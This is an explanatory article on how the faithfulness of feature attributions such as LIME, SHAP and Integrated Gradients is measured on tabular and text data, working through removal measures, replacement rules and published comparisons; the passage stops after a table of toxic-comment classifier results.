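# Measuring the faithfulness of feature attributions on tabular and text data

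## What a faithful feature attribution is

A feature attribution explains one prediction by a machine-learning model. It scores each feature of the input, such as a column of a table or a word in a text, by its influence on the prediction, or it selects a few features as the ones that mattered. Developers use attributions to debug models and to check whether a model relies on information it should ignore, and a bank or a clinic can use them to give reasons for a decision. These uses depend on the attribution matching what the model did, a property researchers call faithfulness. Faithfulness is hard to measure because most models are too complicated for anyone to determine the correct attribution directly.

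Take a record from a table of workers: age 39, weekly hours 40, occupation "clerical". A model puts the probability that this person earns at most $50,000 a year at 0.70. Take also a short film review, "The plot drags but the cast is delightful", which a second model rates as positive with probability 0.80. With illustrative numbers, attributions for the two predictions could look like this:

| Input | Starting value | Scores | Output |
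|---|---|---|---|
| Worker record | 0.50 | occupation +0.18, weekly hours +0.06, age −0.04 | 0.70 |
| Film review | 0.50 | "delightful" +0.42, "but" +0.05, "drags" −0.15, the other five words together −0.02 | 0.80 |

The starting value is the model's average output, which uses no information about the particular input. A feature with a positive score pushed the output towards the predicted class, and one with a negative score pushed it away. In each row, the starting value and the scores add up to the output, as in 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.70. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call explanations of this form additive and write them as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the output, φ₀ the starting value and φᵢ the score of feature i.

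Some attributions are only a set of features, such as {occupation} or {"delightful"}, without scores. Keeping only the few highest-scoring features turns scores into a set, and many tests of faithfulness begin this way.

### Numbers, categories and words

Age and weekly hours are continuous features. Their values have an order and a distance, so 39 is closer to 40 than to 60. Developers usually rescale such columns so that one with large values does not dominate the others. If the ages in the training data run from 19 to 99, a common rule rescales 39 to (39 − 19) / (99 − 19) = 0.25.

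Occupation is a categorical feature whose values are labels without an order. It is usually encoded as a one-hot vector, with one position per category, a 1 in the position for the given category and 0 everywhere else. With five occupations, "clerical" might become (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "sales" (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Any two different occupations are then the same distance apart, √2, so the encoding doesn't capture which jobs are similar. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, normalised the numeric features and one-hot encoded the categorical ones in 32 datasets.

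Words are labels too, but a vocabulary can hold tens of thousands of them, so language models represent each word by an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training places words with similar uses near each other, so "delightful" is close to "charming" and far from "hourly". Categories can also be embedded. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) passed the twelve columns of an income table through an embedding layer and joined the resulting vectors end to end as the input to a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

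One feature can thus be represented by hundreds of numbers inside the model, but attributions meant for readers usually still treat it as one feature. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that an explanation of a text classifier should refer to the presence or absence of words even when the classifier uses embeddings, because readers can't interpret a score for the 212th coordinate of the embedding of "delightful".

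### Where attributions come from

An explainer is a method that produces feature attributions. Five explainers recur in the work on faithfulness:

- Omission, also known as feature ablation, takes out one feature at a time and uses the change in the model's output as that feature's score. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) has a variant for sentences, which drops each word in turn and measures how far the network's internal representation of the sentence moves.
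- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.
- Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory: a feature's score is a weighted average of the changes in output when that feature joins each possible set of the others. The estimate comes from a linear regression like LIME's, with weights that follow from the theory.
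- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts at a neutral baseline input, which for text can be an embedding of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input. Along the way it adds up the gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input number.
- Anchors, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, returns an if-then rule that holds the prediction in place with high probability whatever the other features are. For "This movie is not bad" the rule was that "not" and "bad" occur; for one income model it was "no capital gain or loss, never married", which fixed the prediction at no more than $50,000.

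These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where identical rankings would give 1.

Not all of this disagreement is error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs take their actual values. Both attributions are defensible, even though the model is simple enough to read in full.

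### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, an attribution that ranks "delightful" as the most important word for a positive prediction is plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the model ignored everything except the word "but", which it had learned to associate with positive reviews. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as a property that an explanation can have whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

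Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning that a faithful explanation describes how the model decided and need not be a good argument for the correct answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. The explanation looks absurd but was probably faithful, since the word counts and the fall in accuracy are both what we would expect if the classifier had learned to recognise message headers. A list of religious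 words would have been more plausible but would have hidden this fault.

In practice, it is easy to confuse how much a model relied on a word with whether it was right to. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) scores words in film reviews by erasing them, and a word gets a negative score if the model predicts the human label better without it. "Stunning" gets −0.83 in a sentence that annotators had labelled positive. The score can help explain the model's mistakes (it may have taken a positive sentence for a strongly positive one), but it mixes reliance with correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human labels in tests of faithfulness, because an explainer should be able to account for wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Ge and colleagues follow the same rule and compare the model only with itself, before and after a change to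 the input.

### Why nobody can simply check

Jacovi and Goldberg object to asking people which attributions are right, because anyone who could answer would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. People can only judge whether an attribution agrees with how they would have solved the task themselves, which is plausibility. Asking annotators to mark the important words in advance does not help either, because annotators mark the words they think the model ought to use.

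An indirect version of the idea is to test whether people make better decisions when they see the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give a counterexample in which an explainer highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, yet the highlights would contain no information about which words the model had used. The case is artificial, but they point out that any correlation between plausible explanations and correct predictions would have some of the same effect. In their example of a high-stakes use, a judge reads an explanation of a model's forecast of reoffending and takes it for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but not faithful may then be worse than none.

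Without human judgments as a reference, the correct attributions would have to come from the model itself, and normally they can't be read from it. Researchers can inspect a neural network's parameters, but no parameter records that a particular prediction depended on the word "delightful". Very simple models are the exception, and researchers use them to check the measures of faithfulness.

Another reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree is that an attribution reduces a complicated computation to a few numbers. It always loses some information, and a careful search can always find inputs where the loss shows. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is unattainable and that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explainer is for a given model, task or kind of input.

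### Changing the input and watching the output

An attribution can still be tested by experiment, because it is a claim about which features the model relied on. If the model relied mainly on "occupation" for the clerical worker, then changing the occupation should move the output well away from 0.70, while changing the age should move it little. If the output is still 0.69 whatever the occupation, that is evidence against the attribution. The test doesn't require looking inside the model or knowing what the worker really earns.

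Every test of this kind involves three choices:

- which features to change: the highest-ranked one, the top few, or everything except the top few;
- what to put in their place;
- how to score the change in output, for example by the fall in probability or by whether the predicted label flips.

Designing an explainer involves much the same choices as designing a faithfulness test. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explainers, including LIME and SHAP, differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. A test may therefore replace features the same way as the explainer it evaluates, in which case it partly checks the explainer against itself.

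The experiment works best when each feature contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind such tests but expressly decline to endorse it. If the review had called the cast "delightful and charming", deleting either word alone might change nothing, even though the model used both. The output may also fall merely because the altered input is unlike anything the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate such artefacts from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution, so they based the design of their explainer on axioms instead, which are formal properties that any attribution should have. Their method, Integrated Gradients, still needs a baseline, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive method contains some such assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent.

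Tables and text differ in how a removed feature can be replaced. A sentence missing a word is still roughly a sentence, and many language models accept inputs of any length, but a model trained on three columns needs three values. Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input, so a removed age needs a replacement value. On the scale above, 0 would mean a 19-year-old. A one-hot vector of zeros would match no occupation in the data.

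Ribeiro and colleagues had to treat text and tables differently when they built Anchors. For text, they replaced words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar embeddings. For tables, they kept the columns in the rule fixed and sampled the rest of the row, as a whole, from real data. In their tests, Ge and colleagues replaced words in film reviews with the embedding of an "unknown" symbol, but they did not use this procedure on the income table because they considered it unsuitable for categorical features.

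## Measures that remove features

A removal measure compares a model's output on an input with its output after some features are removed. Let N be the set of all features, S the set of removed features, and R(x, S) the input x after a replacement rule R is applied to the features in S. The rule might delete the words in S, or replace a number with its column's mean. The output f is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original input. Every formula below includes R, so an explanation's score is always relative to a particular replacement rule.

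### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the selected features disappear, and sufficiency is the fall when only the selected features remain:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(R(x, S)), higher is better
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(R(x, N∖S)), lower is better

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both require the model's probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot drags but the cast is delightful" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation selects the word "delightful". Without that word the probability is 0.55, and with only that word it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. These figures mean little until we compare them with those of another explanation or a random word. If the review without "plot" scores 0.88, "plot" has a comprehensiveness of only 0.02.

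Sufficiency can also be negative. If "delightful" alone scored 0.95, because "drags" no longer lowered the score, sufficiency would be −0.05. That counts as better than 0, even though a sufficiency of 0 would mean the word alone reproduced the original output exactly.

Both results depend on how many features S contains. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, credit the measures to DeYoung and colleagues and avoid choosing a number by averaging over every size of S. Let S_l be the l highest-ranked of L features. Average comprehensiveness is the mean of f(x) − f(R(x, S_l)) over l = 0, 1, …, L, and average sufficiency is the mean of f(x) − f(R(x, N∖S_l)) over the same values. A published comprehensiveness of 0.35 may come from a single size of S or from an average like this, and the two aren't comparable.

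### Label flips and deletion curves

The decision flip ratio also works for models that return only a label. It is the share of inputs for which g(R(x, S)) ≠ g(x), where g is the predicted label. The review above does not flip, because 0.55 is still positive. A review that started at 0.60 would flip after a fall of 0.11. The ratio therefore depends partly on how close the inputs are to the model's decision boundary, which has nothing to do with the explanation. Another version removes features in ranked order and records the fraction that must be removed to change the label, or 1 if the label never changes.

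The result of a removal test also depends on the text that remains. Ge and colleagues describe two sentences that differ only in the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, which the model labels positive and negative. An explanation selects the last word in both cases. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases, and the model can give that text only one label, so the explanation passes the test on one sentence and fails on the other.

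A deletion curve plots the output as the features go one after another. If the most relevant features go first, a good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. If the least relevant go first, the output should hold up for a long time and the area should be large. Taking the area as the mean height of the curve,

- area, most relevant first = mean of f(R(x, S_l)) over l = 0, …, L
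- area, least relevant first = mean of f(R(x, N∖S_l)) over l = 0, …, L

Average comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the area for removing the most relevant features first, and average sufficiency is f(x) minus the area for removing the least relevant first. Image researchers often call these two areas Deletion and Insertion, because adding features to a blank input from the top of the ranking produces the same inputs as removing them from the bottom. These equalities hold only if the same R is used to remove features in both directions.

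### Correlations and squared errors

The next three measures treat attribution scores as predictions. If a feature has a score of φᵢ, removing it should lower the output by about φᵢ, or at least in proportion to φᵢ.

- Faithfulness Estimate = correlation, over the features i, between φᵢ and f(x) − f(R(x, {i}))
- Faithfulness Correlation = correlation, over many subsets S, between the sum of φᵢ for i in S and f(x) − f(R(x, S))
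- infidelity = mean, over many subsets S, of the squared difference between the sum of φᵢ for i in S and f(x) − f(R(x, S))

The correlations should be high and infidelity low. Sarpong and Commey give infidelity in a more general form, E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²], where I is a random change to the input. In the removal version, I only indicates which features are removed. If I is Gaussian noise instead, infidelity tests how the output responds to jitter.

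Monotonicity adds features to a blank input, from the lowest-ranked to the highest, and the output should rise at each step. Zhou and Shah use a graded version, the rank correlation between the output and the step number.

All four measures need probabilities or some other numerical output. None of them needs gradients, although the explainer under test might.

### Two words that do the same job

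Redundant words cause trouble for any measure that removes one feature at a time. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", but with a smaller case every measure can be worked out by hand. Let the review be "Delightful, charming film", and let the model return 0.90 if at least one of the two adjectives is present and 0.40 otherwise. A reasonable attribution gives 0.25 to each adjective and 0 to "film". These are the Shapley values, and they add up to the total fall of 0.50. Suppose a tie-break ranks "delightful" above "charming".

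| Measure | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top word | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | the word looks irrelevant |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | the pair accounts for the whole fall |
| Sufficiency, top word | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | the word looks like a complete explanation |
| Decision flip, top word | no flip | failure |
| Fraction removed before a flip | 2 of 3 | the best any ranking can do |
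| Area, most relevant first | 0.65 | the best any ranking can do |
| Area, least relevant first | 0.775 | the best any ranking can do |
| Faithfulness Estimate | undefined | all three single removals change nothing |
| Faithfulness Correlation, pairs of words | 1.00 | perfect |
| Faithfulness Correlation, all eight subsets | 0.82 | good |
| Monotonicity | 0.40, 0.40, 0.90, 0.90 | the output never falls, though two steps are flat |
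| Infidelity, all eight subsets | 0.031 | small error |

The same word thus has the worst possible comprehensiveness score and a perfect sufficiency score. This is a good reason to publish the two measures together, as researchers often do. Removing several features at once helps, but whether this reveals a ranking error can depend on the order of removal. If a ranking wrongly puts "film" ahead of "charming", the area for most relevant first rises from 0.65 to 0.775, but the area for least relevant first stays at 0.775 because "delightful" alone keeps the output high.

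The attribution with the lowest infidelity can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. For a given distribution of changes, Sarpong and Commey give this attribution as the solution of a least-squares regression. For the three-word review, the solution is about 0.19 for each adjective and −0.06 for "film", which the model ignores. Its infidelity is 0.020, lower than that of the Shapley values. The negative score arises because the regression fits a sum to a model that is not additive.

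### Order, proportion and size

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, decision flips and the two areas use the scores only to rank the features. Zhou and Shah call such measures value-agnostic, meaning that two attributions with the same ranking always get the same result. Faithfulness Correlation also depends on the proportions between the scores, though multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change it. Infidelity depends on the actual size of the scores.

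Take a model of worker records that simply adds. Its output is 0.30 when all three columns are gone. Occupation adds 0.20, weekly hours 0.18 and age 0.01, which makes 0.69 in total, and the label flips below 0.50. Here are four attributions for the same prediction:

| Scores for occupation, hours, age | Removing the top column | Faithfulness Correlation, all subsets | Infidelity, all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
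| 0.20, 0.18, 0.01 (correct) | 0.49, flips | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.18, 0.20, 0.01 (two scores swapped) | 0.51, no flip | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 0.40, 0.36, 0.02 (all doubled) | 0.49, flips | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| 1.00, 0.02, 0.01 (order right, sizes wrong) | 0.49, flips | 0.76 | 0.269 |

The swapped scores are almost exactly right but fail the flip test. The scores in the last row are badly wrong, because they make weekly hours look negligible when hours matter nearly as much as occupation. They still get a perfect result on every measure that uses only the order of the features.

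The choice of measure depends on what readers will see. An interface that highlights the three most important words needs attributions in the right order, but a bank that tells an applicant how much each column counted needs attributions of the right size. A high comprehensiveness score is not evidence that the sizes are right.

### One name for several quantities

Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 taxonomy, write that researchers have measured faithfulness "in several inequivalent ways". Besides removal tests and infidelity, they list completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for a reference input. This is a weak test, because in the three-word review an attribution that gives 0.50 to "film" and nothing to either adjective passes it exactly.

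Some of these measures also retrain the model. ROAR ("remove and retrain") masks the highest-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random masking. Because the new model was trained on masked inputs, a fall in accuracy can no longer be explained by the inputs being unfamiliar. But it is a different model, and it may rely on features that the original did not use, such as "charming" when "delightful" is masked everywhere.

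The removal measures also give conflicting results in practice. Zhou and Shah compared explainers on a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews. The sentences averaged 19 words, and words were removed by literally deleting them. The gradient explainer in the table scores each word by the size of the gradient with respect to its embedding.

| Explainer | Average comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Average sufficiency (lower is better) | Flips after removing the top word (higher is better) | Words removed before a flip (lower is better) | Rank correlation, single removals (higher is better) | Monotonicity, rank correlation (higher is better) |
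|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Omission | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

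LIME is the best of these methods on three of the six measures, and omission is the best on two. Omission's perfect rank correlation follows from its definition, because it scores each word by the change in output when that word is removed, and the measure compares the scores with that same change.

Random scores do best on monotonicity, and LIME does worst. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a fundamental flaw in the measure. At least one flaw follows from the definition, which allows a wrong attribution to score higher than a correct one. Suppose a model adds up the scores given earlier for the longer review, starting from 0.50, and treats the five minor words as one feature. Adding features from the lowest score upwards begins with "drags", which counts against the prediction, so the output runs 0.50, 0.35, 0.33, 0.38, 0.80. The rank correlation between output and step number is 0.30, even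 though the attribution is correct. An attribution that wrongly ranks "but" above "delightful" produces 0.50, 0.35, 0.33, 0.75, 0.80 and a correlation of 0.60.

If a measure captured faithfulness, there would be little reason to use any explainer except one that maximises it. Zhou and Shah built such an explainer by searching for the ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, better than LIME on both, and took slightly less time. The search might have exploited quirks of the two formulas. The explainer also needed the fewest removals to flip a label, 25.2% of the words, which is some evidence against this. However, the evidence is limited because the flip test deletes words in the same way as the measures that guided the search.

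#### Ten measures on text and tables

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran ten faithfulness measures on twelve tasks, four with text and two with tables. Four of the measures use the attribution scores, and six use only the order of the features. On film reviews classified by an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, Kernel SHAP had the best Insertion result of all nine explainers, 0.913, but the second-worst Deletion result, 0.508. Integrated Gradients scored 0.832 on Insertion and 0.167 on Deletion. Overall, Integrated Gradients beat Kernel SHAP on seven measures and lost on three, so the choice of measure can determine which explainer ranks higher.

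The names are also less stable than they look:

- Infidelity in *DeepFaith* is a correlation, for which higher is better, whereas Sarpong and Commey define it as a squared error.
- The Faithfulness Estimate of Guo and colleagues pools removals from many inputs and uses Pearson correlation, which depends on the proportions between scores. Zhou and Shah trace their single-removal measure to the same 2018 work, but they calculate it for one input at a time and use rank correlation, which ignores the proportions.
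- Monotonicity Correlation in *DeepFaith* relates the scores to the variance of the output under changes. It does not ask whether the output rises as features return.

Settings also differ between kinds of data. For Faithfulness Correlation, Guo and colleagues removed ten words at a time from texts and drew 100 samples, but removed one column at a time from tables and drew 30. The tables have only seven or eight columns, so the 30 samples can contain at most seven or eight different removals. Removing one column at a time also fails to show the effect of redundant columns, for the same reason that removing single words from "Delightful, charming film" was uninformative. *DeepFaith* reports a Faithfulness Correlation for its own explainer of 0.172 on film reviews and 0.961 on a table of wholesale customers, but these scores are not directly comparable.

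That explainer is a neural network trained to produce attributions, and it had the best or joint-best average rank on all twelve tasks. There are three reasons to discount this result. Part of its training maximised the correlation between summed scores and changes in output, which is similar to what four of the ten measures reward. LIME and Kernel SHAP ran with only 10 samples per explanation, on reviews of up to 500 words. The detailed results also contain at least one error, since two different image tasks have identical figures in every cell.

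Guo and colleagues argue that the ten measures have a common optimum. They prove that an attribution is optimal on all ten if it maximises the correlation for every possible collection of subsets. This condition is so strong that no attribution meets it even for the three-word review. If we remove nothing, then "delightful", then both adjectives, the output falls by 0, 0 and 0.50, and the correlation reaches 1 only if "delightful" has a score of 0. If we remove "charming" first instead, "charming" must have a score of 0. Both scores cannot be 0, because the sums would then never vary and the correlation would be undefined. So the theorem does not show that the measures agree on models with redundant features.

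### The replacement rule as a parameter

Every number so far depends on the removal rule R. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common choices: a fixed reference value, an average over values drawn without regard to the remaining features, and an average over values that fit the remaining features. The two averages agree in general only if the features are independent. Words and columns need separate discussion, but a linear model is enough to show that the choice of R can determine which attribution is best.

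Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, so the output is 1.2. If R sets a removed feature to 0, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 0.9, so x₂ matters more. If R instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ matters more. The rankings differ because a feature's effect depends on its weight times its value under the first rule, but only on its weight under the second.

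Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*, a study of image classifiers released in December 2025. When zeros replace the removed features, the Deletion score favours explainers that rank features by weight times value, including Integrated Gradients and omission. They say that with uniform noise, it favours explainers that rank by weight, from the largest down. The claim about noise seems to have a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the output on average when the weight is positive, and a lower Deletion score is better, so the best order under their definition starts with the smallest weight. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion, because ranking by weight alone still differs from ranking by weight times value.

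Picard and colleagues tested the same dependence on two real networks, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs. They generated more than 20,000 explanations and scored them with Deletion and Insertion under 11 replacement rules. Some rules added noise and others filled in a constant such as zero or the mean. The rest averaged or shuffled neighbouring pixels, or kept part of the image's frequency spectrum. For the ResNet50, they compared over 15 explainers on more than 2,000 images and found that the Deletion ranking changed heavily with the rule. The ranking was similarly unstable for the transformer.

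The Insertion ranking was much steadier, but this was because Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and on average 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. Most of the Deletion score came from images similar to the training data. Picard and colleagues judged similarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion may therefore reward explainers for quickly restoring an image that resembles the training data, whatever the network relied on.

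No existing rule avoided the trade-off between removing information and keeping the images close to the training data. With most rules, the network still confidently predicted a class after the whole image had been replaced, so the replacement did not work as a blank input. Picard and colleagues did better with a replacement image optimised for each network to bring the activity before its final layer close to zero. An earlier study had proposed subtracting Deletion from Insertion as a remedy, but the ranking still depended on the rule.

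The linear calculation applies to any numerical input, including the columns of a table, but the experiments use only images. Several of the 11 rules, such as averaging neighbouring pixels, have no obvious counterpart for a word or an occupation.

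## Removing words from a text

Text looks like the easiest kind of input to remove features from, because its length can vary. A classifier that returns a probability for "The plot drags but the cast is delightful" will also return one for the seven words that remain without "delightful". Many language models even have a symbol for a missing word. The developers of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification, trained it to fill gaps in sentences and marked each gap with a special mask token. (Tokens are the units in which language models process text, usually words or pieces of words.)

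Removing words can still leave text that isn't normal. Deletion can leave an unfinished sentence, such as "The plot drags but the cast is". BERT is trained to fill in masked words before it becomes a classifier. Developers then fine-tune it to classify film reviews by training it further on labelled reviews, which normally contain no mask tokens.

### Five replacement rules

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing a word from the input of a transformer, the type of network used in BERT. A transformer starts with an embedding vector for each token and information about the token's position. Each layer then updates every token's vector using a weighted average over all the tokens, and these weights are called attention.

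- Cutting the word out makes the text shorter, and every later token moves up by one position.
- A mask token can take the word's place. The length of the text and the positions of the other words stay the same.
- With the zero vector, the word's embedding becomes a row of zeros. The position is still occupied, so the other tokens give some of their attention to a vector that belongs to no word.
- An attention mask leaves the word in the text but sets its attention weights to 0, and the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 again. If a token gave weights of 0.5 to "delightful", 0.3 to "cast" and 0.2 to "drags", the new weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Positions stay the same.
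- Averaging uses a second language model, which proposes words for the gap. The classifier processes the text once with each proposal, and the result is the average of its outputs, weighted by the probability of each proposal.

Suppose the second model assigns probability 0.5 to "excellent", 0.3 to "dull" and 0.2 to "fine", and the classifier's outputs for the three completed reviews are 0.95, 0.20 and 0.70. The weighted average is 0.475 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.675. In the earlier example, deleting "delightful" lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.55, a comprehensiveness of 0.35. Averaging over replacements would instead give about 0.23. The replacements depend on the remaining words, and praise is likely after "The plot drags but the cast is". If the second model produced only words such as "charming", the output would hardly fall, even if the classifier had relied heavily on "delightful".

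### Which rule disturbs a model least

To compare the rules, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, on two tasks. In SST-2, the model labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. In SNLI, it labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. They trained ten copies of each model per task, each with a different random seed for the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy under each rule. Because the choice of tokens did not depend on the rule, they attributed any difference in accuracy between rules to how much the altered texts differed from the model's training data.

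The attention mask and the mask token disturbed the models least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 points of accuracy for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, for BERT on SST-2. Cutting words out was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask, for RoBERTa on SST-2. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, even though it is the only one of the five that fills the gap with real words.

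The result for averaging deserves less weight than the others. Averaging is more than ten times slower, so Hase and colleagues used only one random removal per input with it. For the other four rules, they took the majority prediction over ten random removals per input. When 80% of the tokens are removed, a given token has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of surviving in at least one of ten draws. The majority vote therefore used most of the text, while averaging used a fifth of it. Some of the 10 points must come from this difference, but the published figures don't show how many.

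Accuracy is also an imperfect measure in general, because a rule can score well by leaving information behind. Unlike cutting words out, the attention mask and the mask token preserve the original positions of the remaining words. A model that uses those positions will be more accurate under these two rules for a reason that has little to do with unfamiliar input. Still, the zero vector also preserves positions and did badly, so positions can't be the whole explanation.

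### Scores that depend on the random seed

An altered text that is unlike the training data is an out-of-distribution input. Researchers had long worried about such inputs, but Hase and colleagues thought the usual reasons were too weak and set out a new argument:

1. People who read a feature attribution expect it to reflect how the model has learned, from data, to treat features as evidence for or against a decision.
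2. The score of a removed word depends on the model's output for the altered text.
3. The altered text contains something that the training data did not, such as a mask token, so the data did not teach the model what to output for it.
4. Other things then largely determine that output: the random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and settings that the developer chose for unrelated reasons.
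5. The score therefore partly reflects these accidents, and readers mistake them for something the model learned.

They call such a score socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information than people expect. The argument applies both to explainers that remove words and to the measures that evaluate them.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. Replacing the only word with a mask token produces the same input for every word in the dictionary. The classifier's output for that input, f(mask), therefore enters every score, even though the mask token never occurs in the training data.

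Suppose one copy of the classifier gives "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and the mask token a 0.50 probability of being positive. Both words then get a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. A second copy, trained with another seed, gives the same outputs for both words but gives the mask token a 0.90 probability of being positive. "Delightful" now scores 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and "dreadful" scores 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The first copy appears to rely on both words equally and the second appears to ignore "delightful", even though the two copies learned the same things about these words.

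In an older version of this worry, Hooker and colleagues argued that after a removal, nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues object that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, since replacing the features changed its output. They argue that asking what the output would have been if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

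I don't expect this objection to justify the usual reading of the scores, and they don't either. It shows that a removal measure correctly reflects how this model responds to this kind of damage, which may be what a developer who expects damaged text in practice wants to know. Premise 1 concerns the other readers, who want to know which words the model learned to use.

Premise 3 varies most from case to case. The single-word classifier is an extreme case because removing its one word destroys the entire input. Replacing one word of a 300-word article with a mask token leaves a text very close to the original, and what the model learned from similar articles still constrains its output. Sufficiency tests are closer to the single-word classifier, since they may keep only 5% of the words.

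### Two models, one blank text

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show how far the outputs of toxic-comment classifiers can diverge on damaged text. They took BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks and used Integrated Gradients to rank the words of each input. They then replaced the words one at a time with the symbol for an unknown word, starting with the highest ranked, until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of words replaced by then, and an input whose label never changes counts as fully replaced. The table gives the score in percent.

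| Task | Performance (F1), BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments, toxic or not | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

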